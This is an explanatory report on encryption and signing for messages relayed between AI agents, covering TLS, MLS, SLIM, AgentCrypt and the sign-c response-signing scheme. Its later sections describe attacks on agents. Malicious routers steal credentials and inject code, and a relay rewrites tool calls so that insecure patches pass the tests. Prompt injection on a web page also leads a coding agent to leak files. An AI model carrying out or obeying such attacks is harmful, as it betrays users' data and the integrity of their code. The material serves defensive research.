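# Hop-by-hop and end-to-end encryption as a model for messages relayed between AI agents

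## Encryption per hop, encryption end to end, and how agents pass messages

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, such as calling a tool or sending a message to another agent. Agents often work in groups, and messages between them rarely travel directly. A message may pass through a program that divides up the task, a service that picks which model will answer, a queue that holds messages until they are collected, or another agent that translates or summarises. Each of these is a relay, meaning that it handles the message between the sender and the intended recipient. Many relays can read and change the messages they carry.

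Long before language models existed, network engineers distinguished two ways of encrypting traffic that crosses intermediaries. Hop-by-hop encryption protects each link separately, so every relay decrypts the message and encrypts it again for the next link. With end-to-end encryption, only the endpoints, the parties entitled to read the message and act on it, can decrypt it, and the relays carry data they cannot read. Most email uses hop-by-hop encryption, while Signal and WhatsApp use end-to-end encryption.

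The distinction between hop-by-hop and end-to-end encryption does not fully carry over to AI agents. A mail server can deliver a message without reading its contents, but some relays between agents exist to read a message and rewrite it.

### One message across two relays

Suppose program A sends a message to program B through two relays, R1 and R2, so that the message crosses three links: A to R1, R1 to R2, and R2 to B. The standard protection for a single link is TLS (Transport Layer Security), the protocol behind "https" web addresses. When A connects to R1, R1 presents a certificate that ties its name to a public key. A checks the certificate, and the two programs agree on secret keys for that connection alone. A then encrypts the message under those keys, so anyone tapping the line sees only scrambled data.

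The TLS connection from A ends, or "terminates", at R1, which decrypts the message and holds it in memory as plaintext (readable form). R1 looks up the next address, opens a separate TLS connection to R2 with keys that A has never held, and encrypts the message again. R2 does the same to pass the message to B. Eavesdroppers on the three connections can't read the message, but both relays can, and so can anyone who controls their machines or reads their logs. The Internet-Draft *End-to-End Encryption and Purpose-Bound Governance for Agent-to-Agent Messaging* (Chapman, 2026), a working document submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), lists gateways, brokers, hosting providers, and the platform that runs either agent as the parties in this position when agents talk.

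For end-to-end encryption, B first publishes a public key and keeps the matching private key secret. A uses the public key to set up a message key that only A and B can compute, encrypts the message body with that key, and sends the result through the same chain of TLS connections. When R1 removes the TLS layer, it can read the address but cannot decrypt the body.

| Place | TLS on each link | End-to-end encryption inside TLS |
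|---|---|---|
| A | Plaintext; keys for link A–R1 | Plaintext; the same link keys, plus the message key |
| R1 | Plaintext; keys for links A–R1 and R1–R2 | Readable address, unreadable body; the same link keys, no message key |
| R2 | Plaintext; keys for links R1–R2 and R2–B | Readable address, unreadable body; the same link keys, no message key |
| B | Plaintext; keys for link R2–B | Plaintext; the same link keys, plus the message key |

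TLS is still useful when messages are encrypted end to end, because it hides the address from people listening on the line. *An Overview of Messaging Systems and Their Applicability to Agentic AI* (Muscariello, Papalini and colleagues, 2026) describes SLIM, a messaging system for agents that has both layers. It uses TLS on every connection and, inside that, Messaging Layer Security (MLS), a standard for end-to-end encryption in groups. SLIM's routing nodes can read the channel name but not the message body. Metadata (who is writing to whom, how much, and when) stays visible in any such design.

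This depends on A having the right public key for B. If A obtains the key through R1, and R1 substitutes its own, R1 can decrypt and read the message, then re-encrypt it for B without A or B noticing. Chapman's draft guards against a form of this substitution by building each agent's identifier from its public key and requiring the same key to appear in the agent's encryption credential.

### Secrecy, integrity and origin

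People tend to use "encrypted" for three separate properties: secrecy (who can read a message), integrity (whose changes to it the recipient can detect), and origin (who wrote it). They conflate the three because TLS provides a version of each on a single link. An eavesdropper cannot read the traffic, any alteration on the link makes decryption fail, and the certificate identifies the server at the other end.

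When a message passes through two relays, the guarantees of TLS no longer extend from A to B. If R2 changes "40" to "400" before encrypting the message for B, B's TLS software reports no error, because the message was not altered between R2 and B. TLS, in Chapman's words, "authenticates a connection rather than a statement", so B can verify that it is connected to R2 but not that A wrote the message.

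A document can need protection against tampering even if it isn't secret. Under the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), for example, every agent publishes an Agent Card, a short structured file that gives its name, skills, address and the credentials it expects. Most cards are public, but anyone who changes the address in a card can divert other agents' tasks to a different server.

A2A Protocol's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* therefore lets publishers sign their cards. The publisher first puts the card into a canonical form, which omits default values, sorts the fields by name and removes spare spaces. It then signs that text with its private key and attaches the signature to the card. A client that receives the card rebuilds the canonical form without the signature and uses the publisher's public key to check that the signature matches. A registry can re-indent the file without breaking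 the signature, but changing one letter of the address makes the check fail. The signature leaves the card readable to everyone along the way but exposes any change to its content. The documentation of AG2, a framework for building agents, contrasts this with TLS, which protects the card only while a connection carries it, whereas the signature travels with the card and still holds after the card has been cached or stored on disk.

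A client can establish origin from a valid signature only if it knows whose key it is. Ghumare (2026) warns in *A2A v1.0*, a guide for developers, that signing shows whether a card is intact but not whether the organisation behind the key should be given the work. Message signatures rely on the same mechanism as card signatures.

A message can also be secret without proof of its origin. Anyone can use B's public key to encrypt a message to B, so B cannot tell who placed an encrypted but unsigned order for 400 chairs. Origin also becomes harder to establish as chains grow. When one agent calls a second, which calls a third, the third sees only its immediate caller. Another IETF draft, on access tokens for A2A, therefore lists the original requester's identity among the things a chain of agents has to preserve.

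### The end-to-end argument

The case for putting protection at the ends predates the web. In *End-to-End Arguments in System Design*, Saltzer, Reed and Clark (1984) argued that some functions can work completely and correctly only with the help of the application at each end of the communication. A partial version inside the network may still improve performance.

Their main example is a "careful file transfer" from computer A to computer B. A program reads the file from A's disk and splits it into packets, the network carries the packets to B, and a program there reassembles them and writes the file to B's disk. A disk may return bad data, software at either end may copy data incorrectly, a processor or memory chip may briefly malfunction, the network may lose or garble a packet, and either machine may crash halfway. A perfect network would remove just one of these dangers. The remedy is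 to store a checksum, a short number computed from the file's contents, alongside the original. After the transfer, B reads the new copy back from its own disk, recomputes the checksum and sends it to A for comparison. If the two differ, the programs try again. With that check in place, a more reliable network makes retries rarer but doesn't affect whether the result is right.

At M.I.T., several local networks exchanged data through gateways that verified a checksum on each hop. Programmers knew about the checksums and assumed the network was reliable. But one gateway, which was faulty and not hostile, swapped a pair of bytes about once in every million bytes while copying data from its input to its output, where no checksum covered them. An operating system's source files passed through that gateway repeatedly, and some were corrupted. Their owners had to repair them by hand from old printed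 listings. TLS on each link similarly leaves a message unprotected inside a relay.

Saltzer and colleagues also apply the end-to-end argument to encryption. If the network encrypts the data, the application has to trust it with the keys. The data are then unencrypted between the point where the network decrypts them and the program that uses them, and that program must still check that the message is authentic. They see one good reason for a network to encrypt everything anyway, which is to stop a careless or misbehaving program from sending out unencrypted information. But they treat this as a separate requirement that end-to-end encryption does not meet, and they don't consider network encryption a substitute for end-to-end encryption.

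They also qualify the argument on grounds of performance. If a network loses one packet in a hundred and a program checks the file only at the end, a file of 100 packets arrives whole about 37 per cent of the time, and a file of 1,000 packets about once in 23,000 attempts. Retrying lost packets inside the network is plainly worthwhile here. How much of this to do is an engineering trade-off, because a function in the network adds overhead for every application, including those that do not need it, and the network often has too little information about the task to do the job efficiently. The argument therefore allows relays to do useful work, provided that correctness does not depend on it.

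The paper calls the argument a guideline, not an absolute rule. A passage reproduced in UT Austin course notes (2025) adds that identifying the end points takes some care. They are easy to identify in a file transfer, where the network only has to deliver the bits it received, but can be hard to identify when agents relay messages.

### The relays in an agent pipeline

An orchestrator is the agent or program that divides a task and passes the parts to other agents. It normally reads everything, because it has to read an instruction to divide it. A model router sits between agents and the companies that run language models. It forwards each request to one of those companies, perhaps chosen by price or by the difficulty of the request, and returns the answer. TLS terminates at the router, so the router can read the full text of every request unless the sender adds another layer of encryption.

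A tool server offers agents functions such as search, a database or payments, and it becomes a relay when it calls another service to do the work. A message broker collects messages from many programs and distributes them to others. Muscariello and colleagues, who favour SLIM, compare it with older brokers and find that MQTT, NATS and Kafka rely mainly on encrypting the connection. Kafka also keeps its messages in a lasting log that programs can replay later. If the sender has not encrypted the content, a broker that keeps such a log can hold readable copies long after delivery. The last common type of relay is the intermediate agent, whose language model reads one message and writes another.

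The choice of encryption depends mostly on whether a relay is meant to forward the content unchanged, as a broker does, or transform it, as a translator or summariser does. A fair way to tell the two apart is to ask whether the sender would object to a change. A sender would object to the swapped bytes at M.I.T., which were a fault, but not to a translation they had asked for. End-to-end encryption suits a forwarding relay, which needs little more than an address, but stops a transforming relay from working at all. A translator can still translate a text that has been signed as a whole, but the signature check will then fail, just as it would after a forgery.

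The same program can both forward and transform messages. A router that passes a request along unchanged is forwarding it, but one that trims a long conversation to fit a model's limit is transforming it. An orchestrator may do both with one message, rewriting the instruction and forwarding the attached file unchanged.

*Mediators and Relays* (Hardman, 2018) uses "relay" more narrowly than this report does, for a party that decrypts nothing and that the sender can ignore when choosing encryption. A "mediator" has its own keys. The agents it describes are digital-identity software, with no language model involved. In Hardman's example, Bob has an assistant, Carl, who screens his mail. Alice seals her letter to Bob and puts it in a second envelope addressed to Carl, with a note asking him to forward it. Carl opens only the outer envelope. Mediators and relays both deliver the letter as Alice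 wrote it, so this report counts both as forwarding relays. A translating agent is neither, because it would have to open the inner envelope and write a new letter.

### What the two main agent protocols protect

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) gives agents a common way to use other programs' tools and data. The Agent2Agent (A2A) protocol lets agents from different makers find one another, hand over tasks and return results. Anthropic proposed MCP in November 2024, and Google proposed A2A in April 2025 (Kong, Lin and colleagues, *A Survey of LLM-Driven AI Agent Communication*, 2025). Both have spread quickly. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports more than 400 million monthly downloads of MCP's development kits, and the Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026) reports production use of A2A in several industries.

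MCP's current version, dated 28 July 2026, mainly protects access. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) requires servers that issue access tokens to use HTTPS (web traffic over TLS). Each token is valid for one MCP server, which must reject tokens meant for anyone else. To call another service, the server must obtain a separate token and may not pass on the one it received. These rules apply hop-by-hop security to credentials. They keep a tool server from reusing a client's token elsewhere, but they don't limit what the server reads in the request or writes in the next one, and they don't require message content to be signed or encrypted.

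Model Context Protocol's HTTP transport copies selected fields from the body of a request into its headers, so that intermediaries such as load balancers, gateways and monitoring tools can route and inspect the request without parsing the body. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body, one of these headers gives the operation and another gives the name of the tool or resource. A gateway could in principle route on those headers alone, even if it could not read the body, though for now it normally can.

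A2A's specification requires TLS in production, advises clients to check the server's certificate, and requires servers to authenticate every request. Signing an agent card is optional. The specification goes beyond the single hop in its guidance on credentials. An agent may need a credential in the middle of a task, for instance to call a paid service, and if that credential travels inside the messages, every agent in the chain is exposed to it. The specification recommends sending credentials over a separate secure channel. Failing that, it recommends binding them to the agent that asked and encrypting sensitive ones so that only this agent can read them. Ordinary content has less protection. Chapman criticizes current agent protocols for securing the hop and the caller but providing no confidentiality for the message itself. A2A accepts extensions, and Chapman's proposal is written as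 one.

### An order for 40 chairs

For example, a buyer's agent might be told to order 40 chairs for at most £6,000. The order contains the spending cap, a delivery address, a payment token (a code that allows a charge to the buyer's account) and free text asking for chairs that stack and will not scratch a wooden floor. The buyer's agent gives the order to an orchestrator. Because the supplier works in another language, the orchestrator sends the order through a model router to a translating agent. The translated order then goes to the supplier's agent, and a payment tool makes the charge.

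With TLS on all five links, an outsider listening to the network learns nothing about the chairs. But the order is in plaintext in every program that handles it. The model router could copy the payment token. The translating agent could change £6,000 to £16,000, by mistake or on purpose, and the supplier's agent could not detect the change, because its connection authenticates only the translating agent.

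If the buyer's agent instead encrypts the whole order to the supplier's agent, those dangers disappear, but no agent in between can translate the order. Saltzer and colleagues' reasoning would suggest moving the translation to the supplier's agent, which needs the plaintext anyway. That may well work, since many language models translate competently, but the buyer then depends on the supplier's reading of the order and can no longer choose the translator. Parts of the order also have different endpoints, since the supplier needs the address but only the payment tool needs the token.

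## The case for relays that cannot read

Under TLS alone, relays hold the plaintext of an order even when they don't need it to do their work. The sender therefore has to trust each relay's operator, the operator's staff, the company that hosts the machines and anyone who later obtains the logs.

An operator can promise not to read or keep messages, but a sender has no ordinary way to check. Copying a message leaves it unchanged, so a relay that stores every message looks the same from outside as one that stores none. An audit describes the system only on the day it is done. Even a sincere operator may be hacked, sold, or ordered by a court to hand over whatever it can read. If the sender encrypts the message to the recipient, the sender no longer has to rely on the operator's promise. A relay that only forwards messages can still deliver it, but the operator loses a readable audit trail.

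This argument is stronger for agents for two reasons. First, Chapman observes that agent messaging is spreading from single organisations to exchanges between parties with separate interests, such as a person and a business, who may have no reason to trust each other's suppliers. Second, a relay may itself be an agent, which can disclose a message without an attacker. Karthikeyan, Guo and colleagues (2025) argue in *AgentCrypt*, a paper from J.P. Morgan's AI research group, that an agent with private data and a way to send messages out can leak through an ordinary mistake. They don't consider a low leak rate in tests sufficient, because an attacker can pick the cases that get through. Having another model scan what a relay sends doesn't help either, because the relay has already seen the data by then.

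### How Messaging Layer Security works

Two programs can agree on a shared key fairly easily, but it is harder for a group, because members join, leave and go offline, and the key has to change as they do. *The Messaging Layer Security (MLS) Protocol* (Barnes, Beurdouche and colleagues, 2023) sets out a method for groups of two to several thousand. The IETF published it in July 2023 as RFC 9420, a Proposed Standard, after public review. MLS has a firmer status than any of the agent protocols built on it.

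MLS relies on two supporting services. A Delivery Service carries the messages, and MLS is designed to keep them secret and intact even if an attacker controls the service. An Authentication Service confirms which key belongs to which member, and members have to trust it.

A group's history is divided into epochs. In each epoch, the members share one secret and derive their message keys from it. Every change of membership starts a new epoch with a new secret. Suppose the buyer's agent and the supplier's agent from the chair order already form a group, and the buyer wants to add a haulier's agent to arrange delivery.

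1. The haulier's agent has already placed a KeyPackage, a signed file with its identity and a public key, in a directory.
2. The buyer's agent downloads the file and sends the group a Proposal to add the haulier, followed by a Commit, which starts the new epoch.
3. The buyer's agent sends the haulier's agent a Welcome message, encrypted to the key in the KeyPackage, with what it needs to compute the new secret.
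4. The supplier's agent processes the Commit and arrives at the same secret.

The haulier's agent can read messages from then on but none from before, so it never sees the haggling over price. If it needs something from an earlier message, another member has to send it again.

Removing a member means getting a fresh secret to everyone else, and MLS uses a tree of keys to do this with few encryptions. In a group of eight, members A to H are the leaves of a tree whose branches join in pairs. Every leaf and every join has a key pair. A member knows the private key at a join only if the member's leaf lies below that join, so A and B share one key, A to D share another, and all eight share the key at the top. In outline, three encryptions are enough to get a new secret to A to G but not H: one under the key that A to D share, one under the key that E and F share, and one under G's own key. H holds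 none of those private keys, so it cannot follow the group into the next epoch. In a full tree of 1,024 members, removing one takes ten encryptions instead of 1,023.

Members must also delete old keys once they have replaced them, so someone who breaks into the supplier's agent today and steals its keys can't decrypt messages recorded last month. This property is known as forward secrecy. Members also renew their own keys, which locks out a thief who stole an earlier set (post-compromise security). Barnes and colleagues suggest doing so every few hours or days. Both protections cover only the encrypted traffic, so a thief who breaks into an agent can still read any decrypted messages it keeps in its memory or logs.

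Every member of an MLS group can read every message sent to the group. The chair order would therefore need at least two groups, one with the supplier's agent for sending the address and one with the payment tool for sending the token.

### SLIM

Muscariello, Papalini and colleagues (2026), in *Secure Low-Latency Interactive Messaging (SLIM)*, specify a way to run agent protocols such as A2A and MCP over MLS. They work at Cisco and wrote the specification for AGNTCY, a project that builds infrastructure for agents. The current version is an Internet-Draft from November 2026 that expires in May 2027. It is intended as an Informational document, not a standard. In July 2026 the same authors described SLIM as a new entrant with early production deployments.

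In SLIM, routing nodes deliver messages, and a session layer in the agents' own software encrypts them (AGNTCY, 2026). The nodes forward each message by its four-part name (organisation, namespace, service and instance). One participant, the moderator, invites and removes the others. In MLS terms, the routing nodes are the untrusted Delivery Service, and under the specification they may not act as the Authentication Service. The last part of an agent's name derives from its authenticated identity, but the name alone does not prove that identity. The session layer has to check it, and does so only if that check is enabled in the deployment.

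MLS is also optional. Muscariello and colleagues state that without it, the content has no protection from the routing nodes. A company told that its partner uses SLIM still needs to ask whether MLS is switched on.

Their July overview also describes a quick way to eject a compromised agent by revoking its access token without changing the keys in the tree. Honest routing nodes would then stop serving the agent. But it would still hold the current epoch's secret and could decrypt any message that reached it by another route, such as through a relay that ignored the revocation. To avoid trusting relays, the group also needs to remove the agent through MLS. The November specification does require that, when MLS is used, removed members cannot decrypt later messages.

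### Signed evidence and limits on use

Chapman's draft places MLS inside A2A, which carries the encrypted messages as data it cannot interpret. The draft has weaker status than readers of SLIM might expect of work in this field. Version 03, dated 1 August 2026, is an independent submission by a single author at a company called Qwixl. It is intended for Experimental status and expires on 2 February 2027.

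The draft also lets a recipient prove who issued a message, which encryption alone does not. Each encrypted message contains a "Governed Object", a signed envelope that holds the content, the issuer's identity, the time of issue, the purpose of the disclosure and, optionally, an expiry time. The identifier contains the issuer's public key, so anyone who has the decrypted object can verify the signature years later, offline, even if the issuer's company has closed. If the buyer denies having ordered 40 chairs, the supplier can produce the signed order without asking a relay for its logs.

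Before acting on a Governed Object, the receiver has to make six checks in a fixed order:

1. The object has the required structure.
2. The signature is valid.
3. The signer is the same MLS member that sent the message.
4. The object has not expired.
5. The receiver has not accepted it before.
6. The receiver's own settings permit the stated purpose.

Chapman warns that developers easily leave out the third check. Suppose the buyer's agent once signed an order for a different supplier, and someone who received that order now sends it to this one. The signature is genuine and this supplier has never seen the order, so without the third check the supplier may well start filling it.

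The list of permitted purposes must come from the receiver's configuration, never from the message. Chapman proposes a public register of purposes, beginning with five for payments: placing a hold on funds, confirming, capturing the money, releasing the hold and issuing a receipt. A "capture" label doesn't by itself authorise anyone to take the money, so the receiver needs separate controls for authorisation.

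None of this stops the supplier's agent, after decrypting the delivery address, from ignoring the stated purpose and selling the address to an advertiser. Chapman concedes this, but argues that the signed record "converts an undetectable breach into an attributable one". That seems too generous. The record would help in a dispute because it shows the terms on which the buyer disclosed the address, but someone still has to discover that the supplier broke those terms.

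The design is also new. An open-source implementation called Atom runs in a small public network, and its group tests involve three agents on one machine. Test cases written from the draft's text exposed a fault in Atom. When a sender gave both a short lifetime and a distant expiry date, the software followed the date, so a sender could keep a short-lived permission alive indefinitely. Group changes are also fragile, because a relay that can't read messages can still disrupt a group by failing to deliver a Commit. A member that misses a Commit stays in the old epoch and can't decrypt what follows, and the draft's only remedy is to drop the session and start again.

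### Who vouches for the keys

The usual practical objection is that keys are hard to manage across company boundaries. Each company has to know which keys belong to the other's agents, replace them when they expire and withdraw them after a theft, perhaps for thousands of agents that exist for only minutes. MLS leaves the problem to its trusted Authentication Service, and SLIM leaves it to whichever identity providers a deployment configures.

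Chapman's key-based identifiers solve part of the problem because nobody needs a directory to match an identifier to its key. An agent that receives an invitation naming a particular identifier must break off if the key it then downloads doesn't match. But such an identifier only shows control of a key, so the buyer still has to learn from another source that it belongs to the chair supplier. The draft also uses one key for both group membership and signatures, so anyone who steals it can use it for both.

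The objection is serious, but it doesn't favour leaving messages readable. Verifying who wrote a message also requires the sender's key, so signing without encryption carries much the same burden. Two companies can also detect a false key from a directory by comparing keys over the telephone or in a contract, but no such comparison will reveal that a relay has kept a copy of a message. Comparing keys works well for companies with a continuing relationship, but less well for agents that find each other in a public directory and trade only once.

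Microsoft's *E2E Encrypted Agent Messaging*, a developer tutorial for its agent toolkit, recommends a component that opens an encrypted channel only after the other agent has proved control of its identity key and reached a minimum trust score. In the example, the threshold is 700 and the other agent scores 850. The toolkit uses the Signal protocol instead of MLS. The agent that opens the channel combines its own keys with keys the other agent published in advance, and both derive the same secret. Each message then has its own key, and the agents exchange new key material whenever the conversation changes direction. The method protects a conversation between two agents, so an agent sending the same message to ten others has to encrypt it ten times. The tutorial supplies working code and advises replacing its in-memory key store with a proper database in production, but it gives no adoption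 figures.

### AgentCrypt's three levels

The designs so far assume that the sending agent encrypts the right content to the right recipient. AgentCrypt, which Karthikeyan and colleagues in the J.P. Morgan group published in December 2025, drops that assumption. It allows for a language model that makes any mistake or is fully controlled by an attacker. Ordinary software around the model handles the encryption, and the model can't switch it off.

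At Level 1 agents exchange plaintext, which suits only public information. At Level 2 an agent may fetch private data for someone but not compute with it. Every cell of the database carries a policy stating who may read it, and the tool that fetches a cell encrypts it under that policy before the agent receives it. At Level 3 the agent computes with readable data, and a software wrapper encrypts the result on its way out. (An optional variant computes on data that stay encrypted, at a considerable cost in speed.)

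The encryption is identity-based, so any piece of text can serve as a public key. A Key Generation Center runs a setup step once, publishing a master public key and keeping a master secret. To encrypt something for "Aaron's manager", a program needs only the master public key and those words. Whoever holds that role shows the Center that they do and receives the matching private key.

In one of the paper's examples, a human resources agent asks an assistant agent to send Aron's salary to his manager, Alice. The assistant confuses Aron with Aaron and fetches Aaron's record. The tool has encrypted that record for Aaron's manager, so Alice receives it but can't read it. The task fails, but Aaron's salary stays private.

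The problem of keys between organisations is worse here, because the centre can derive every private key from the master secret and so could decrypt any message it obtained. That may be acceptable inside a bank, which owns the data anyway. Between two banks, one of them or a third party would have to run the centre, and any bank not running it would have to rely on a promise it could not check, which encryption was supposed to make unnecessary.

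### A credit score through three relays

A loan application is the most telling example for relays. Agent 1, which decides on the loan, needs the applicant's credit score from Agent 5, which manages the database. The request passes through Agents 2 to 4 (a credit gateway, a bureau network and a bureau's own agent). If Agent 5 returns the score as plaintext, all three see it on the way back and may store it. Under AgentCrypt, the score leaves the database encrypted for Agent 1, so Agents 2 to 4 pass along data they can't read.

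Karthikeyan and colleagues describe a case in which an ambiguous name leads Agent 5 to the wrong person's credit history, which then sits in the memory or logs of all five agents. Encryption limits the damage by making those copies unreadable. It helps less with outgoing requests. In another of their cases, the bureau network misreads a routing rule about billing and sends a request containing the customer's personal details to the wrong bureau. Encrypting the score doesn't protect those details, so the sender would have to encrypt them separately for Agent 5 and let the relays read only what they need to choose a route.

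### What a result may reveal

Encrypting each item for its proper readers is not enough once an agent computes with several items. Suppose Alice may see her own salary and that of Bob, who reports to her, but not Charlie's. She asks an agent to return her own salary if Charlie earns more than 100,000, and Bob's otherwise. Say she earns 130,000 and Bob earns 90,000. If the answer is 130,000, she learns that Charlie earns more than 100,000, even though she was entitled to see the number returned.

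In AgentCrypt, a result inherits the intersection of its inputs' policies, so only someone entitled to read every input may read the output. In the example, Dana heads the department and has access to all three salaries.

| Input | Who may read it |
|---|---|
| Alice's salary | Alice, Dana |
| Bob's salary | Bob, Alice, Dana |
| Charlie's salary | Charlie, Dana |
| Any result that uses all three | Dana |

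The wrapper joins the three policies into one piece of text and encrypts the answer under it. The Key Generation Center will issue the matching private key only to someone who satisfies all three policies. Alice doesn't, so she can't open the answer, whichever salary it contains. The rule covers everything that entered the model's context, whether or not it appears in the reply. A model under an attacker's control might still try to signal Charlie's salary through the length or timing of unreadable messages, so the wrapper also checks the recipient's permissions first and blocks the reply if they are insufficient.

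Applied strictly, the rule would make most statistics useless, because hardly anyone is allowed to see every salary behind an average. Karthikeyan and colleagues therefore allow approved tools, such as one that computes an average, to attach a more permissive policy to their output. This creates a small risk of leaks. If Alice learns the average of her salary and one other, she can work out the other. The standard defence is to add random noise to such results, but the paper treats its use in conversations between language models as unsolved.

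In one of the paper's set-ups, a compliance agent must read the messages it relays so that it can filter requests and answers. The database agent encrypts its answer for the compliance agent, which decrypts it and encrypts it again for the next agent, so the design falls back on hop-by-hop encryption. The compliance agent was good at stopping one person from asking for another's data by name, but it let through questions about who ranked highest or lowest, which its instructions expressly forbade.

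### The 914 scenarios and the tags

Karthikeyan and colleagues tested AgentCrypt on 914 scenarios, using invented databases modelled on American and European privacy rules. Privacy held in all 914. The agents completed the task correctly in 84 per cent of scenarios overall, but this rate varied widely.

| Type of scenario | Number | Task correct |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional questions like Alice's | 40 | 100% |
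| Impersonation of another user | 74 | 98.6% |
| Private code sent towards the wrong repository | 22 | 61.3% |
| Data sent to the wrong agent in a four-hop chain | 36 | 48.2% |
| Details let slip while scheduling or negotiating | 34 | 10% |
| Re-enactments of two real data thefts | 12 | 0% |

The total also counts a core set of 144 scenarios four times, once for each of four ordinary kinds of error, and the agents averaged about 96 per cent on those. Their average on the other 338, which include the attacks and the longer chains, works out at about 63 per cent. These cases are deliberately difficult, so they don't measure how often agents fail in normal use, but they do show that the design gives up some reliability to keep messages private. When an agent in a chain misroutes a credit score, nobody learns the score, but the loan decision doesn't get made.

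The wrapper encrypts every output whatever the model does, so a leak in these tests would have meant a bug in the wrapper. The perfect privacy result therefore shows less than it seems to, but it does support the claim that the protection doesn't depend on the model behaving well. In one re-enacted theft, hidden instructions on a public web page tell a coding agent to copy its owner's private files into a public proposal, and although the agent may obey, what it publishes is unreadable.

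All of this depends on the tags, the policies attached to each item of data before any agent runs. Karthikeyan and colleagues deleted tags from ten databases and sent 120 queries for the affected cells, and every time the system stopped with an error before returning anything. A wrong tag is more dangerous than a missing one, because AgentCrypt enforces it as written. If someone has marked Charlie's salary as open to all employees, the intersection includes Alice, and she can read the answer to her question.

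Where an organisation has no policies yet, the paper suggests using language models to write the tags in advance. This brings back the fallible component the design was meant to exclude, but at a stage when people can still review its output. Free text is also harder to tag than a payroll table, which has separate cells. The chair order's request for chairs that stack and won't scratch a wooden floor is free text, and the buyer could add a door code or a mobile number to the same sentence.

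## The case for relays that can read but not alter

End-to-end encryption stops a relay from reading a message even when the sender would allow it. A company may want its model router to send easy questions to a cheap model, or to keep a log for the company's auditors. Both tasks require the router to read messages but not to change them. On this view, reading and rewriting are separate permissions, and senders often have good reason to grant the first but seldom the second.

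With TLS on each hop, a relay can both read and alter a message. If the sender also signs the message, the relay can still read it but can't alter it unnoticed. Suppose the buyer's agent signs the order for 40 chairs but leaves it readable. The model router can see that the order is routine and choose a cheap model for it. If the router changes £6,000 to £16,000, the next agent that checks the signature will reject the order. The router can still refuse to deliver the order.

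A relay that can only read messages can still steal secrets from them. Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent Is Mine*, tested 428 routers and found 17 that touched cloud credentials the researchers had planted and nine that injected malicious code. Signatures can reveal injected code but not the theft of credentials, so anyone who lets relays read messages has to keep secrets out of the readable part. The buyer could encrypt the payment token so that only the payment tool can decrypt it, and sign the rest of the order but leave it readable.

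### What the model wrote and what the agent runs

Rewriting is especially dangerous in a model's response to an agent. The response usually contains prose and one or more tool calls, which are structured instructions that name a tool and its arguments, and the agent's software carries them out. A coding agent's tools run on the developer's machine, so a tool call carries the developer's own authority, as *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) points out. If a router changes a call's arguments, the agent runs the changed call.

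The sign-c paper (May 2026), which proposes a scheme for signing model responses, calls this the response-path integrity gap. The agent executes an instruction but cannot check that the model produced it. The paper studies "bring your own key" set-ups, in which a user points the agent at a relay and supplies their own key for the model provider. It reports that roughly 88 per cent of mainstream agents use such set-ups.

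In this attack, the relay changes one field after the model has finished writing. This differs from prompt injection, where an attacker plants text in an agent's input and has to get the model to obey it. A model's safety training may help it resist prompt injection but has no effect on later edits to its answer, so a more capable or better-behaved model would be just as exposed.

### Passing tests, unsafe code

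The sign-c team ran the attack on their own installation of new-api, a popular open-source relay, with five models from different companies. They first used real bug reports from Django, a web framework. Twelve of the 18 reports they examined were suitable, giving 60 cases across the five models. Each case had a hidden security check and public tests that a developer would see. The relay altered the model's code so that the code could still fix the bug while opening a security hole.

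The altered code defeated the hidden check in 69.0 per cent of Django cases, compared with 10.5 per cent when the relay was honest. It passed the public tests in 51.7 per cent. The 69.0 per cent figure overstates how often the attack would have gone unnoticed, because it includes patches that failed the public tests, which a developer would probably have sent back.

On APPS, a collection of programming exercises, 99.7 per cent of the solutions that passed the public tests contained the weakened code. The pass rate fell only from 65.4 per cent with an honest relay to 62.4 per cent under attack, so a developer watching the tests would have had little reason for suspicion.

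The team also followed one Django bug through Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The model's version kept a line that makes visitors' text safe to display on a web page, but the relay replaced it with one that skips this step. All the unit tests passed, and the agent reported a verified fix. The same thing happened with all five models.

The problem extends beyond code. On Agent Security Bench, which simulates agents in ten professional roles, the relay redirected 89.1 per cent of tasks, while prompt injection placed directly in the user's request succeeded in 42.6 per cent. The team warns that the two figures aren't directly comparable, because the relay attack doesn't depend on the model following injected instructions. On AgentDojo, another set of simulated tasks, the relay attack succeeded in 72.5 per cent of cases, and the agents still completed about half of their users' tasks.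 Under prompt injection they completed only 11.4 per cent, which makes that attack much easier to notice.

Software that inspects what arrives at the agent missed most of the alterations. With false alarms limited to 5 per cent, the best detector caught 30 per cent of the altered APPS solutions and 9 per cent of the Django ones. A plausible line of code looks the same whether the model or the relay wrote it, so the agent needs evidence of where the line came from.

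### How sign-c works

In sign-c, a small program called a gateway sits in front of the model and another, called a shim, sits beside the agent, with any relays between them. The gateway signs the parts of each response that determine what the agent will do. These are the tool calls in order, each with its identifier, tool name and arguments, and the "finish reason", which records why the model stopped. The gateway does not sign the prose or the usage figures.

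Because relays often reformat responses harmlessly, the gateway first puts the signed parts into a canonical form, as A2A does for agent cards. It then computes a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the content does, and signs a record with four parts:

b = (s, t, H(κ(q)), H(κ(c)))

Here s is the session, t is the turn within it, q is the request and c is the set of fields the agent will execute. κ produces the canonical form and H computes the hash. The shim rebuilds the record from what it sent and received, and lets the agent act only if the record matches and the signature is valid.

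Each part of the record exposes a different kind of tampering. If the relay edits a tool call, the hash of c changes. If it replays a genuine response from an earlier session or an earlier turn, the session or turn in the record is wrong. If it gives the model a different question and returns the unaltered answer, the hash of q doesn't match the question the agent asked. The shim signs outgoing requests in the same way, so the gateway can also reject an altered request before it reaches the model.

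A relay might remove the signature and pass the response off as one from a provider that doesn't sign. To catch this, the shim must already have the provider's key and a record that the provider signs its responses. It can fetch both directly from the provider's website over TLS. Where all traffic must go through the relay, the shim's installation package can include them, much as browsers ship with a list of sites that they will only contact over HTTPS. Once the key and policy are pinned in this way, the shim treats a missing signature as a failure. The relay can still block the response, but the user will notice that.

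In tests, the shim rejected every altered response and accepted all 694 unaltered AgentDojo responses it checked. It added a median of 2.97 milliseconds, or 0.0167 per cent of the roughly 18 seconds the model took to answer.

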